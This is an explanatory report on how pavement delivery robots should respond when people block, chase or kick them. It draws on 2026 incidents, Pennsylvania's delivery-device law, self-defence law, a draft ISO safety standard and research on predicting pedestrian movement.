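# How a small autonomous robot should respond when a person blocks, chases or shouts at it

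## Why do people block, chase and attack small robots?

A small autonomous robot is one that moves among the public at roughly walking speed without a person continuously steering it. The most familiar kind is the pavement delivery robot, a locked box on wheels that carries a meal or some groceries to a customer a mile or two away. Several thousand of them work in American cities and on college campuses. Most passers-by ignore them. Some help them, and others stand in their way, run after them, shout at them or kick them. Researchers call the hostile behaviour *robot abuse*, meaning verbal or physical aggression towards a robot, without implying that the robot suffers.

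Developers have to decide in advance how the robot will respond when someone blocks, chases or attacks it, and they can't do that well without some idea of what the person wants.

### The robot and its software

The delivery robot that Avride, an autonomous-vehicle company, builds for Uber Eats is a typical example, and it was involved in many of the incidents of 2026. It is just under three feet tall, with a short red flag and a camera on top, according to PhillyVoice's *Robots to invade Center City sidewalks* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphians are messing with Uber Eats delivery robots* (2026) reports that it has cameras, ultrasonic sensors and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), travels at up to 5 mph, carries up to 55 pounds, runs for 12 hours between charges and costs about $10,000. Avride says it weighs about 150 pounds. Almost anyone who can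 run can therefore catch it, and with a full load it is heavy enough to hurt a person it drives into.

The customer opens the cargo compartment with a phone app. If anyone else tries to open it or carry the robot off, a remote operator gets an alert. The operator watches the robot's sensors and can advise the robot, speak through it or drive it. Fox News quotes Avride as saying that its operators then check the sensors and decide what to do.

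Between alerts the software runs on its own, repeating a four-stage loop many times a second. Perception turns camera images and laser returns into a list of things, such as a wall, a bin or a person walking left, with the position and speed of each. Prediction estimates where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed that move the robot along its route while avoiding those predicted positions. Control turns the chosen path into wheel commands. A person who blocks the robot on purpose mainly disrupts prediction, because forecasts of pedestrian movement usually assume that the pedestrian is going somewhere.

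Avride says its robots usually stop when a person interferes and drive on once the person has finished. Starship Technologies, an older and larger operator, said in 2023 that its robots try to go round the person or play a polite request to move, and have a loud siren for tampering (quoted in Interesting Engineering's *Food delivery robots are being robbed in the US*).

### The incidents of 2026

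Uber Eats launched Avride delivery robots in central Philadelphia on 10 March. Within three weeks, a man had sat on one as it was about to cross a street, somebody had written "DESTROY ME PLZ" on one, and two people had kicked one over. Security cameras on a passing karaoke trolley recorded the kicking, which happened at the entrance of a parking garage around midnight on Saturday 28 March. *Uber Eats delivery robot gets kicked in Center City Philadelphia* (Chebanenko, 2026) reports that the pair also set the robot back on its wheels, a detail most retellings leave out.

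A Philadelphia Inquirer reporter watched one robot for an hour in May for the article *Philly is suddenly teeming with robots. Is resistance futile?* (2026). A small dog barked at it. A man patted it and told it he loved it, and a woman muttered that it was creepy. Then a large group of middle-school-aged children shouted "clanker" (a slur for robots from *Star Wars*) and surrounded it, which made it stop. A passer-by shooed them off and cleared a path, and the robot drove on. Police records and company statistics probably don't include any of these encounters.

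*This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn't get smashed first* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Business Times, describes several worse cases in other cities from the past year. A crowd in Los Angeles surrounded a robot and pounded it. A video of a late-night pile-on there after the 2025 World Series, possibly the same event, drew more than 700,000 views. A man in Miami tried to throw a robot off a bridge. In Sacramento, three men filmed themselves toppling a robot and slamming it on the pavement. They captioned the video "Protecting the world from AI", and it drew nearly 2.5 million views.

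The case that drew the most argument involved no damage at all. Carolyn Marvin, 78, a retired communications professor at the University of Pennsylvania, had been standing in front of Uber Eats robots since the spring, whenever she met one and had the time. On Wednesday 14 October she did so on Filbert Street, on her way home from a flu shot, with a jar of enchilada sauce in one hand and a takeaway biryani in the other. A crowd gathered and somebody called the police. Officers told her several times to move, she refused, and they handcuffed her and cited her for disorderly conduct. She plans to contest the charge as a breach of her constitutional right to protest, and to go on blocking robots, as Hunt (2026), in *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months*, reports. (Pennsylvania law classes the robots as pedestrians but makes them yield to human ones.)

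Marvin's technique matters more to a robot's designer than her arrest does. In a CNN interview reprinted in HeadTopics' *The Arrested Woman Who Won't Let The Robots Pass*, she says she spends 10 or 15 minutes in front of a robot and moves as it moves. A robot that tries to steer round her therefore stays blocked. How the encounter looks to onlookers matters too. Infobae's *Bloquear robots que hacen domicilios puede llevarte a la cárcel* (2026) reports that a neighbour who saw one of Marvin's earlier protests thought the robot had hit her.

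### How often it happens

Nobody outside the companies can say, and it is not obvious that the companies can.

Dan Ives, a technology analyst, estimates that roughly 5,000 delivery robots operate across the United States. Starship operates more than 2,700 in seven countries. Serve Robotics (2026), which must publish figures because it is publicly traded, reported about 2,000 robots deployed but a daily average of only 812 active in the first quarter of 2026. Dividing the number of incidents by the number of robots deployed therefore gives a rate that is far too low.

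The best figure for incomplete deliveries also comes from Serve. Its chief executive, Ali Kashani, said in Business Insider's *Can humans and robots peacefully co-exist?* (2026) that 11 of a recent 10,000 deliveries were incomplete, counting falls, infrastructure problems and human interference together. Benzinga's *Serve Robotics Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) gives a completion rate of 99.9% for the third quarter, which is consistent with this. If the figures are right, people stop at most about one Serve delivery in 900.

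But that is an upper limit on lost deliveries, and we can infer very little from it about how often people interfere. If someone kicks a robot over and the next passer-by stands it up again, the food still arrives and the delivery counts as complete. In Semafor's *Robot companies contend with human mischief* (2026), Kashani gave a looser figure, saying that issues arise in "less than 1% of 100,000 trips". The wording is unclear, but taken literally it allows for almost 1,000 incidents in 100,000 trips. That is about nine times the rate of incomplete deliveries, and both statements could easily be true.

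The other operators give less information about interference. Starship's chief executive says that nobody has stolen a robot in nine million deliveries, and that interference is too rare for the company to track as a major metric, so there is no figure to check. The chief executive of Coco Robotics calls abuse and vandalism "immaterial to the business", which describes their financial effect rather than their frequency. Avride publishes nothing on the subject. A much higher figure of 1,600 acts of vandalism in 80,000 deliveries, or 2%, circulates for Kiwibot, an earlier operator at Berkeley. Lautier's *Les robots de livraison se font tabasser en pleine rue* repeats this figure without giving a source, and it should carry little weight until somebody finds the original.

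Public records don't fill the gap. When an Avride robot bumped into Li Gordon-Washington at a Philadelphia corner in April, she needed about ten phone calls and half a day to report it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (2026) found no federal agency that keeps a tally of such incidents, and the state transport department said hers was the first officially reported in Pennsylvania. Attacks on robots also go unrecorded. Philadelphia's police say they learn of one only if a person reports it, and Serve says it doesn't call the police unless a situation is dangerous. In Chicago, where about 100 robots operate, a petition against them has more than 1,000 entries in its "incidents" field, but these are complaints about the robots, and they come only from people who visited the petition.

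Interference serious enough to end a delivery looks rare on any one trip, but it is not rare across a fleet. At Serve's failure rate, nine million deliveries would include nearly 10,000 failures, and people would have caused an unknown share of these. Probably no one counts the most common encounter, in which somebody steps in front of the robot for half a minute to see what happens.

### What people want

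Curiosity, as in that half-minute test, is the motive Avride talks about most. The company expects people in a new area to step in front of a robot to see how it reacts, and says their curiosity usually passes within a minute or so. Avride obviously benefits if people see this behaviour as harmless, but the Philadelphia scenes mostly support its account.

Play can start the same way and go further. In the closest study of it, Japanese researchers had Robovie 2, a remotely operated robot, patrol a shopping complex in Osaka and ask people in its way to step aside. Unsupervised children, particularly in groups, blocked it on purpose. Some went on to insult, kick and punch it, and the researchers later wrote an escape method for the robot. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues also interviewed children who had mistreated it. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*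 reports that, in their 2015 paper, 74% of the children (17) described the robot as human-like and 13% (three) as machine-like, and half thought they were causing it stress or pain. Most said they were curious about the robot's reactions or enjoyed the abuse. The sample was small, with 23 usable interviews of children aged five to nine.

These children hit the robot even though they saw it as something like a person, and some of them did it to see its reactions. A robot that responds to mistreatment in an interesting way may therefore encourage more of it.

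Research on adults points in a similar direction. Lindsay Ouellette, a psychologist who wrote her dissertation at Temple University on the abuse of mobile robots, compared two reasons for kicking one: that the robot deserved it, because it was malfunctioning or in the way, and that the kick would earn $100. She expected the faulty robot to provoke more aggression, but she told Billy Penn (2026) that the reward had a much stronger effect, and that giving a robot human-like features did not protect it. In her survey of college students, one in five said that they would consider aggression for $100. Saying so in a survey is very different from attacking a robot on the street, where nobody is offering $100. Online views may be a similar reward, though. Ouellette names online attention as a motive, and the men in Sacramento brought a camera.

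In their caption they also claimed to be acting for a cause, and protest is a separate motive. Marvin objects that the robots displace low-paid delivery workers, create a physical hazard on the pavement and carry cameras. Eunisses Hernandez, a Los Angeles city councillor whose district has many of the robots, thinks that people who feel left behind by AI companies attack the robots because a robot is the closest they get to those companies offline. A protester like Marvin differs from a curious passer-by in how long she stays, which a robot could in principle measure.

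People can find the robots annoying without having any political objection to them. The robots have clogged walkways and blocked ambulances, and Ouellette compares the irritation they cause to people's existing irritation with slow walkers and pedestrians staring at their phones. William Gude, who runs a popular account with videos of delivery robots causing problems in Hollywood, berates them when they get in his way. He also sets fallen ones upright, which he calls a public service, much as he might move a stray shopping cart.

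Fear is harder to find in the reports, perhaps because frightened people leave. Gordon-Washington's case is the clearest example. The robot hit her from behind, she kicked it in what she called a knee-jerk reaction, and by her account it came at her once or twice more. Avride says the robot was completing a turn it had already begun. She would look like a vandal in a video that began just after the robot hit her.

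Theft is another motive. Videos from Los Angeles in 2023 show people kicking robots and forcing them open to take the food. The operators say that nobody manages to steal the robots themselves. Unlike someone who wants footage, a food thief needs the robot to hold still and would prefer not to be seen.

Finally, some of the people in the robot's way are trying to help. The Los Angeles Times article *Crowbar attacks, kid mischief, dog pee* describes a group of Starship robots on a Los Angeles campus that had stopped behind a pile of discarded electric scooters. Students began to move the scooters, but the robots stayed where they were because the students kept crossing in front of them. The students grew irritated at the lack of response, and one told the robots, "We're trying to help you here."

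### One movement, several right answers

To a robot's sensors, those students and Carolyn Marvin would look much the same, like a person who stands close in front, shifts from side to side and doesn't leave. Standing still is safe with both but doesn't get the robot past either, and the remedies differ. The students would have stepped back at once if anything had told them they were in the way, whereas Marvin already knows she is. Standing still for a minute solves the problem with a curious passer-by, but it creates one for somebody who can't get past the robot on a narrow pavement.

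People's reasons for chasing a robot differ more sharply. Fox 29's *Food delivery robot struck by truck while crossing street in Philadelphia* describes a video in which a robot enters a crossing against the signal and a truck hits it. If an onlooker had seen the truck coming and run after the robot, shouting, the robot should have stopped. If the person running and shouting wants to kick the robot, on a wide and empty pavement, stopping makes it easier to kick, and there is at least a case for moving on. The two people may run at the same speed and shout the same word. Software that drives away from every runner would take the robot under the truck in the first case, which is much worse than the dented robot and perhaps lost meal that could result from stopping in the second. A developer who cannot tell the runners apart therefore still has a reason to make the robot stop.

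A kick is no easier to interpret. On 28 March, two people out late on a Saturday kicked a robot. In April, Gordon-Washington kicked one that had just hit her. A rule that drives the robot forward and away after any kick might have prevented the fall in March. In April, the same rule would have driven the 150-pound robot into Gordon-Washington again, because she was still in front of it.

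## What do law, standards and ethics ask of a robot that is obstructed or pursued?

Driving into Gordon-Washington a second time would probably have been illegal as well as dangerous. Pennsylvania requires delivery robots to yield to people on foot, even though it classifies the robots as pedestrians.

### Who has to give way

The classification comes from Act 106, which became law on 1 November 2020 and took effect the following January. The act added a third entry to the definition of "pedestrian" in the state's vehicle code. *Personal Delivery Devices and Making Editorial Changes* (2021), a bulletin from the state transport department (PennDOT), lists all three: an individual on foot, a disabled individual in a wheelchair or similar device, and a "personal delivery device". A personal delivery device is a ground machine for carrying goods that drives autonomously, by remote control or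 both, and weighs no more than 550 pounds empty.

Legal status as a pedestrian helps a robot mainly when it crosses a road. Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia* explains that drivers must yield to it at a crosswalk. It has no such priority among people on foot. Section 8516 of the code, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, requires an operator to "yield the right-of-way, or safely navigate around" all pedestrians and cyclists in a pedestrian area. PennDOT's guidance for companies, *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, mentions only yielding.

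A robot that finds someone in its way may therefore wait or go round. If the person moves when it moves, as Carolyn Marvin does, going round is no longer safe, and the robot has to wait or turn back. Creeping forward until she gives up would be hard to reconcile with a duty to yield. Marvin had priority over the robot on Filbert Street, and the police cited her for disorderly conduct after she ignored their commands, not for failing to give way. The police and the courts decide whether she may stand there for a quarter of an hour, and the robot has no part in enforcing their decision.

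As drafted, Pennsylvania's code requires a robot and a cyclist on a pavement to yield to each other. The cyclist must yield to "any pedestrian", according to the Pennsylvania General Assembly's text of section 3508, and a pedestrian can now be a robot. But the robot must also yield to cyclists. Two robots that meet have the same conflict. A court could probably resolve it, because the code's definitions apply only where the context doesn't clearly indicate otherwise. Software needs a rule in advance, and the obvious one for meeting a cyclist is that the robot waits.

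Developers should not treat the legal limits on speed and braking as safe values. Section 8516 allows 12 mph in a pedestrian area, more than twice the top speed of Avride's robot. A moving robot's energy grows with its weight and with the square of its speed, so a 550-pound robot at 12 mph carries about 21 times as much as Avride's 150-pound robot at 5 mph. A robot could speed away from a chaser within the legal limit and still endanger people on the pavement. The section reproduced in Justia's *Equipment* (2020) requires brakes that bring the robot to a complete stop from 25 mph or less, but it sets no stopping distance. The same code requires a bicycle's brakes to stop it within 15 feet from 15 mph.

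Legislators also expected a person to be able to step in. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1199* (2020), as the House amended it that September, let a robot travel without an operator nearby only if one monitored it remotely and could override it. Companies applying for permission had to explain how a police officer could stop or disable the robot. An officer could then end a stand-off by moving the person or switching off the robot. Towns may also ban the robots from a pavement if, after consulting the operator, they find that the robots are a hazard there, according to Justia's *Local regulation* (2020).

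Under D.C. Council's *Operation of a personal delivery device*, a robot in Washington, DC, also has a pedestrian's rights and obligations, except that it must yield to "traffic". It must clearly display its operator's contact details, which would have spared Gordon-Washington some of her ten phone calls. It must also "not unreasonably interfere with traffic". If "traffic" includes people on foot, a robot that stops across a narrow pavement may satisfy the duty to yield and still break the law. An early draft of Pennsylvania's bill contained a similar duty and said that traffic included pedestrians, but the duty is missing from the list in section 8516.

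### When a person may use force against the robot

Gordon-Washington may have had a legal right to kick the robot that had hit her. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, robot engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, argue in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) that US self-defence law can justify damaging or destroying a robot, even one that would never have hurt anybody.

US law generally allows a person to use force in self-defence if they reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent and the force is proportionate to the threat. A frightened person can be wrong about the robot and still be justified, as long as the belief was reasonable. Imminent means that the harm is happening or about to happen, which rules out both a pre-emptive strike and a kick after the danger has passed. American courts have not accepted invasion of privacy as grounds for force, so objecting to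 the robot's cameras is not a defence.

Proportionality normally limits how much force someone may use in self-defense. A punch doesn't usually justify killing the person who threw it. But a robot is property and has no right to preserve itself, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that even a fairly minor threat can justify destroying it. That leaves reasonable belief as the main point of dispute, and they think the standard should be lower when the threat comes from a robot than when it comes from a person.

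Their reason is that people can read each other. In *Rowe v. United States*, Rowe kicked another man and then stepped back, and the man attacked him with a knife. The court held that stepping back had restored Rowe's right to defend himself, because people widely understand that movement as leaving the fight. No robot movement has such a settled meaning. Copying human manners may not give it one, since in an experiment that Zhu and colleagues cite, people found a robot more trustworthy when it approached quickly, but a human more trustworthy when approaching slowly.

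In the paper's main scenario, which involves no aggressor, a tired person is walking home alone at night while a robot travels quietly behind at a constant and supposedly considerate distance. The person notices that something is following them and grows afraid. When the pavement widens, the robot speeds up to pass on the left. This is a normal overtaking manoeuvre for the robot, but the person hears what sounds like a pursuer speeding up and may lash out.

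Two shorter scenarios work in the same way, with each robot following a rule that a careful designer might well have chosen. At a bus stop, a robot with gaze tracking stays in the centre of a person's view so that they can see it easily, but the person is trying to read the bus numbers and finds its attention frightening. At a blind corner, a legged robot bumps into someone and enters its "safe mode" by sitting down. The person has a split second to interpret the sudden movement and doesn't see it as harmless.

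The paper's scenarios are hypothetical, and its court cases involve people fighting people. Its argument seems weakest on imminence. Zhu and colleagues say that a reasonable belief in imminent physical harm exists in all three scenarios, but a jury might not agree that a robot overtaking at a normal distance was about to hurt someone. Some states also impose a limited duty to retreat in public places. Gordon-Washington's case fits their argument much better than their own examples, because the robot had already struck her and, by her account, came at her again. Nothing in the reports suggests that the two people who kicked a robot over in March had anything to fear from it.

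The paper makes four recommendations:

1. Robotics companies and research organisations should say publicly that in a physical conflict the person's wellbeing always counts for more than the robot's, even if the robot ends up destroyed.
2. Researchers should look for robot behaviours that people react to consistently, and try to turn them into shared norms.
3. Researchers should record how attitudes to robots differ between groups, especially marginalised ones. Police forces have often sent robots to patrol low-income Black neighbourhoods, and drones have repeatedly subjected women to unwelcome surveillance.
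4. Standards bodies such as IEEE, the engineers' professional association, should specify how robots ought to behave around people who neither use them nor understand them. Possible rules include fixed meanings for coloured lights, a ban on silent, stealthy robots and limits on operating at night.

The first could be adopted immediately, and a company would lose little by it except an occasional robot. A vandal might cite it, but it covers only direct physical conflict and doesn't permit anyone to start one. The second matters most for how a robot responds to a chase, because the robot has no reliable equivalent of Rowe's step back, though stopping well short of the person or moving away slowly probably comes closest. Turning to face a pursuer and rolling towards them is the movement most likely to give them a legal defence for whatever they do next.

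### May the robot use force?

Zhu and colleagues describe every self-defence case with three roles: the threat, the protector and the one protected. Their paper covers cases in which the robot is the threat. If the robot is the protector, much depends on whom or what it protects.

A small robot should never use force to protect itself or its cargo. It has no right of self-preservation, so the nearest legal support for hitting back is the rule that people may defend their property. An owner standing beside the robot might rely on that rule to pull a vandal away, but it is a poor basis for automatic force. The robot is worth about $10,000, and the person kicking it could be a small child, as in the Osaka shopping complex, or someone acting in lawful self-defence, whom the robot would be attacking for exercising a legal right.

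Defending a human victim is a much harder case. The law lets one person use force to protect another, and a robot might be the only thing near enough to help. Zhu and colleagues leave the question to future work, though they expect the legal justification to be narrower for a robot than for a person. They note that other researchers have begun to study robots that defend their users.

The practical objections to a delivery robot using force to defend someone seem decisive. It would have to identify the attacker, decide whether the attack was real and use the right amount of force. A parent dragging a child out of the road can look like an attacker, and a 150-pound wheeled robot can use force only by driving into somebody. It can still stop, make a noise and alert its remote operator, who can call for help.

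### What the safety standards cover

The main international safety standard for such machines is ISO 13482, on service robots. Its first edition dates from 2014, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024) is a draft of the second. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them.

The draft requires manufacturers to eliminate the significant hazards or reduce their risks to an acceptable level. These hazards include collisions, mental stress, the robot's autonomous decisions and people being unaware of the robot. For most hazards, the draft gives the same steps: design the hazard out, add safeguards, inform users and verify the result. How reliable a safety function must be depends on how severe the harm could be, how probable it is and whether the person could avoid it.

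Under one definition, a robot's speed can be hazardous either in absolute terms or relative to something else, so a robot that brakes hard in front of someone running after it can create a hazard without driving into anyone.

The draft's treatment of foreseeable misuse builds on ISO 12100, the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery. Under that standard, misuse is reasonably foreseeable if the designer didn't intend it but predictable human behaviour can lead to it, and manufacturers must include it in their risk assessment. Avride expects people to step in front of its robots, so it could hardly call blocking unforeseeable.

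The draft leaves large gaps for delivery robots. It excludes robots that travel faster than 20 km/h (about 12.4 mph), a threshold just above Pennsylvania's pavement speed limit, and it sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic. It also excludes "autonomous driving Cargo e-Transporters", which have their own standard. That term could describe a delivery robot, so a manufacturer would first have to work out which standard applies. The draft also excludes robots for military or public-force use.

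It is unclear whether the second edition of ISO 13482 has been published. ISO's project page still listed it as a final draft in mid-June 2026, and *Robotics*, a page from the German standards body DIN, did the same later that month. By August the testing company Intertek was advertising a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. That is weak evidence of publication, since the company may have used the expected year.

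Legged robots need separate treatment because many fall over when they lose power. Cutting the power makes a wheeled robot safe in most places, but it could drop a legged one onto a child in front of it. ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reports that ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must balance, is due around May 2028.

### Six requirements and an order of priority

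The ISO draft reserves the word "shall" for requirements, as opposed to recommendations. Six requirements for a robot that someone blocks, chases or attacks follow from the law and the arguments above, and a tester could check each of them:

1. The robot shall be at rest before it touches anyone, and shall not set off towards a person within its stopping distance. Testers can check its speed log while a dummy moves into its path. They should repeat the test with bystanders behind and beside it.
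2. After a kick or an insult, the robot shall not move closer to the person, or faster towards them, than it would towards any other passer-by. Testers can compare the two cases directly.
3. The robot shall show where it is about to go before it sets off or turns. Researchers already measure this by asking people to predict a robot's next movement, and the developer should fix the pass mark before the test.
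4. Every message shall be true when the robot plays it. It may announce that the police are coming only if somebody has called them. An auditor can compare the messages with the event log.
5. The robot shall keep identifiable recordings only of incidents, and only for a stated period. An auditor can search the storage for anything older.
6. After the encounter, the robot shall check itself for damage and its path for people before it moves. If it can't continue, the operator shall have it cleared from the pavement within a stated time.

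To meet the fifth requirement, the robot should keep its recording of the minutes before an incident as well as those after it, because a recording that began with Gordon-Washington's kick would leave out the reason for it.

When the requirements conflict with a delivery, the robot should put people first, then property, then the task. It should give up the delivery rather than damage anything, and let itself be damaged rather than risk hurting anyone.

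Suppose a protester stands in front of a robot on a pavement four feet wide, between a wall and a busy road. The robot is 32 inches wide, the most Pennsylvania allows, so a wheelchair user coming up from behind has only 16 inches beside it and can't get past. Marvin says she is careful never to block the pavement for other people, but if she stopped a robot here, the robot would block it.

The delivery comes last in the order of priority, so the robot should back up to the nearest driveway or wider stretch instead of trying to go forward. This wouldn't hinder the protester, but the wheelchair user is directly behind the robot, and reversing would risk hitting the person it is supposed to help. "People first" doesn't settle whether to delay the wheelchair user or risk injuring them, so the order needs a further rule that the robot never risks a collision to end a delay. The robot stays still,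 signals that it needs to reverse, and calls its operator, who can ask the protester to step aside or the wheelchair user to make room. If neither moves, the robot blocks the way until somebody comes to lift it aside.

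## How can a robot tell what the person is doing?

A robot stuck between a protester and a wheelchair user can choose well only if its software has detected both people and can roughly predict what each will do next. The robot can measure each person's position, speed and heading, and detect postures such as an outstretched arm or a raised foot from camera images. Microphones pick up how loud a voice is and sometimes the words. The software can also count how often the same person steps into the robot's path again after the robot changes direction.

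No sensor measures a person's motives. Research on predicting movement uses "intention" in a narrow sense. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) defines a target's intention as the location it is currently trying to reach. By that definition, Carolyn Marvin's intention is to be directly in front of the robot, and her objections to it are not part of that intention. Detecting aggression doesn't reveal motive either. *Aggression in Hindi and English Speech* (2022) treats aggression as a behaviour that can result from several different emotions, so correctly detecting an aggressive voice doesn't establish whether the speaker is angry or frightened.

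Timing may be the best clue that a person is blocking the robot deliberately. The Los Angeles students clearing scooters kept crossing in front of robots that were standing still, whereas Marvin moves when the robot moves. A robot could turn slowly on the spot and check whether the person shifts to match. One match means little, since two people who meet in a corridor often step the same way by accident. Five in a row would be unlikely to be chance, though they wouldn't explain why the person was doing it.

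### Predicting where someone will go

Ordinary forecasts of pedestrian movement fail when a person does something the designers didn't allow for. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposes a way for the robot to detect this quickly and become more cautious.

They start with a model in which people mostly walk efficiently towards a goal. Each step the person could take next gets a score, which is minus the length of the step, minus the distance that would then remain to the goal. Among steps of equal length, one straight towards the goal scores best and one directly away from it scores worst. A formula then converts the scores into probabilities:

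probability of a step = e^(β × its score) ÷ the sum of e^(β × score) over all possible steps

The parameter β (beta) controls how much more probability the model gives to efficient steps. If β is large, the model gives the most efficient step a probability close to 1. If β is zero, every step is equally likely. Other researchers usually interpret β as a measure of how rational the person is, but Fisac and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how well the model fits that person at that moment. For example, someone who walks round a coffee spill that the robot can't see is acting rationally, but the model fits them poorly because it doesn't include the spill.

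The robot doesn't know β, so it keeps a list of about ten possible values with a probability for each. Whenever the person moves, the software does a Bayesian update: it multiplies each value's probability by how likely the movement was under that value, then rescales the results to add up to one. The forecast is an average over all the values, weighted by their probabilities. When low values have most of the probability, the forecast spreads over a wider area, and the planner has to leave more room because it rejects paths with more than a 1% estimated chance of collision.

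Suppose a woman is walking away from the robot towards a bus stop 20 metres away, then turns round and walks straight at it. The figures here are invented. She takes one-metre steps in one of four directions, and β is either 2 (her steps fit the goal of reaching the bus stop well) or 0 (they don't fit it at all). If β is 2, she has a 78% chance of stepping towards the bus stop, 10% of stepping to each side, and 1.4% of stepping back towards the robot. If β is 0, each direction has a 25% chance. The robot starts by treating both values of β as equally likely.

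| What the robot has observed | Probability that the model fits | Forecast chance that her next step is towards the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 50% | 13% |
| Three steps towards the bus stop | 97% | 2% |
| One step back towards the robot | 64% | 10% |
| A second step towards the robot | 9% | 23% |

After two steps, the robot is no longer confident. Fisac and colleagues also move the probabilities back towards equal values between measurements, so that old observations count for less. This would make the robot's confidence drop even faster.

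But the new forecast is that she could go almost anywhere, not that she is coming for the robot. It puts the chance of her taking five more steps straight at the robot at only about one in a thousand, far below the planner's 1% limit. The robot recalculates constantly, so the estimate rises as she gets closer, but aimless wandering is a poor description of someone walking straight at the robot.

One remedy is to add the robot's own position to the list of places a person might be heading for, since the method can already handle several possible goals at once. The model would then fit the woman's movement well again, and the forecast would narrow to a line ending at the robot. But the forecast would be the same for a customer coming to collect dinner, so the robot couldn't use it to distinguish the two.

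Another weakness is that the scoring rule in the paper's main example gives a person who stands still the same score as one who walks straight to the goal, because it counts only distance and standing still wastes none. A person who blocks the robot by standing still therefore seems to fit the model well, and the robot's confidence doesn't fall.

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared it with two versions that kept β fixed, one at a high value and one at a low value. All three did about equally well when the robot's model was complete. When people had to walk round a spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version generally kept further away from them and reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a goal that wasn't on the robot's list, the adaptive version kept about the same distance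 as the others but arrived several seconds earlier.

The method assumes that a person, like a recording, doesn't react to the drone. This simplification is reasonable for most passers-by, but wrong for anyone who blocks or chases the robot, because their movements depend on the robot's.

### Doing it faster, and with other predictors

The idea also works with forecasts that a neural network has learned from data. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) applied it to a simulated self-driving car, widening the network's forecast whenever the other driver did something the network had rated unlikely. In one scene, a driver made a U-turn from the far right-hand lane. The car detected the danger 52 metres before the stop line and stopped safely. Without the confidence estimate, it did so only at 10 metres and crashed. Confidence recovered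 once the network began to predict the rest of the turn correctly, so the car didn't stay overly cautious after a single surprise. However, the researchers tested only two scenes, which they chose because the network was likely to do badly in them, and they tuned a key setting by hand to suit those scenes.

The original calculation is slow because it goes through every position the person might occupy. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, by Lu, Bui and colleagues, replaces it with 8,192 simulated walkers. Each gets a goal and a value of β drawn from the current probabilities, and a graphics processor moves them all forward in parallel. Their final positions form the forecast. This method produces about 125 forecasts a second for one person. That is up to 300 times as fast as plain code on an ordinary processor, but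 only about 29 times as fast when that code is compiled for the same processor.

A robot using the method moved among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room. With five, it still produced 11 forecasts a second. Conditions were easier than on a pavement because a fixed camera tracked the people and a desktop computer did the calculations. Even so, Lu and colleagues report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people not fitting the model. They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot.

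At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts of where several people might move filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues solved this by assuming that anyone standing still on camera would not move fast. That assumption is sensible for someone checking a phone, but it would be wrong for a child who stands in front of a robot and then lunges at it, as some children do with delivery robots.

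### Keeping away from unpredictable people

*Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation* (Pohland, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to make a robot more cautious when it learns to navigate by trial and error, with rewards for reaching its goal and penalties for collisions. Such robots usually train among simulated pedestrians who all follow the same rules, and they do badly around people who don't follow them.

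The researchers made three changes. They added random movement to the simulated pedestrians, increasing it a little at each stage of training. They added a small network that uses each pedestrian's track to estimate how far that person departs from the rules, with 0 for someone who follows them exactly. They also penalised the robot for coming closer to a person than 0.2 metres plus that estimate. The robot could pass 0.2 metres from a pedestrian rated 0 without penalty, but had to stay at least 0.7 metres from one rated 0.5.

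In 100 simulated trials with up to 20 pedestrians who followed three different sets of rules, total collisions fell 82%, from 153 to 28, and the share of trials with any collision fell from 26% to 11%. The robot took no longer to arrive. Most of the gain came from the training, since random movement alone cut collisions to 39. Adding the estimates without the distance penalty raised them back up to 84. Telling a robot which people are unpredictable seems to help little, and may do harm, unless the robot also learns how to respond to them.

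In a test on a small research robot, the people it rated unpredictable were those who stood still or stopped, because the simulated pedestrians in its training had never done either. The method handles these people better than Fisac and colleagues' scoring rule, which treats standing still as normal. But the robot's narrow camera view and slow image processing ruled out testing it with people who zigzagged, let alone people who ran at it. Pohland and colleagues also say that keeping more distance is less effective in tight spaces. It wouldn't help much against a runner either, because the runner is faster than the robot.

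More recent work sets the safety margin from errors in the robot's earlier forecasts. *CoCoNav* (2026) compares each forecast with what the pedestrian then did, and enlarges or shrinks the margin accordingly. It does not assume that the errors follow a particular distribution, which matters because a badly fitting model's uncertainty estimates can also be wrong. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) supplies similar margins to a robot that learns by trial and error. The robot succeeded in about 97% of runs under familiar conditions, and performed better than earlier methods when the pedestrians' speed, behaviour or grouping changed.

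In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026), people sharing a tight space with a robot moved more smoothly when it predicted their movements more accurately, but they got no more done and reported no less discomfort.

### Interpreting scenes and voices

A robot could use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in ordinary language, to interpret people's movements. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) put 4,968 questions about 60 crowded scenes to several such models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. All of them did worse than simple hand-written rules. Those models are now old, and current ones may well do better. The human judges also often disagreed with each other, so some scenes have no agreed answer. That finding is less likely to become outdated.

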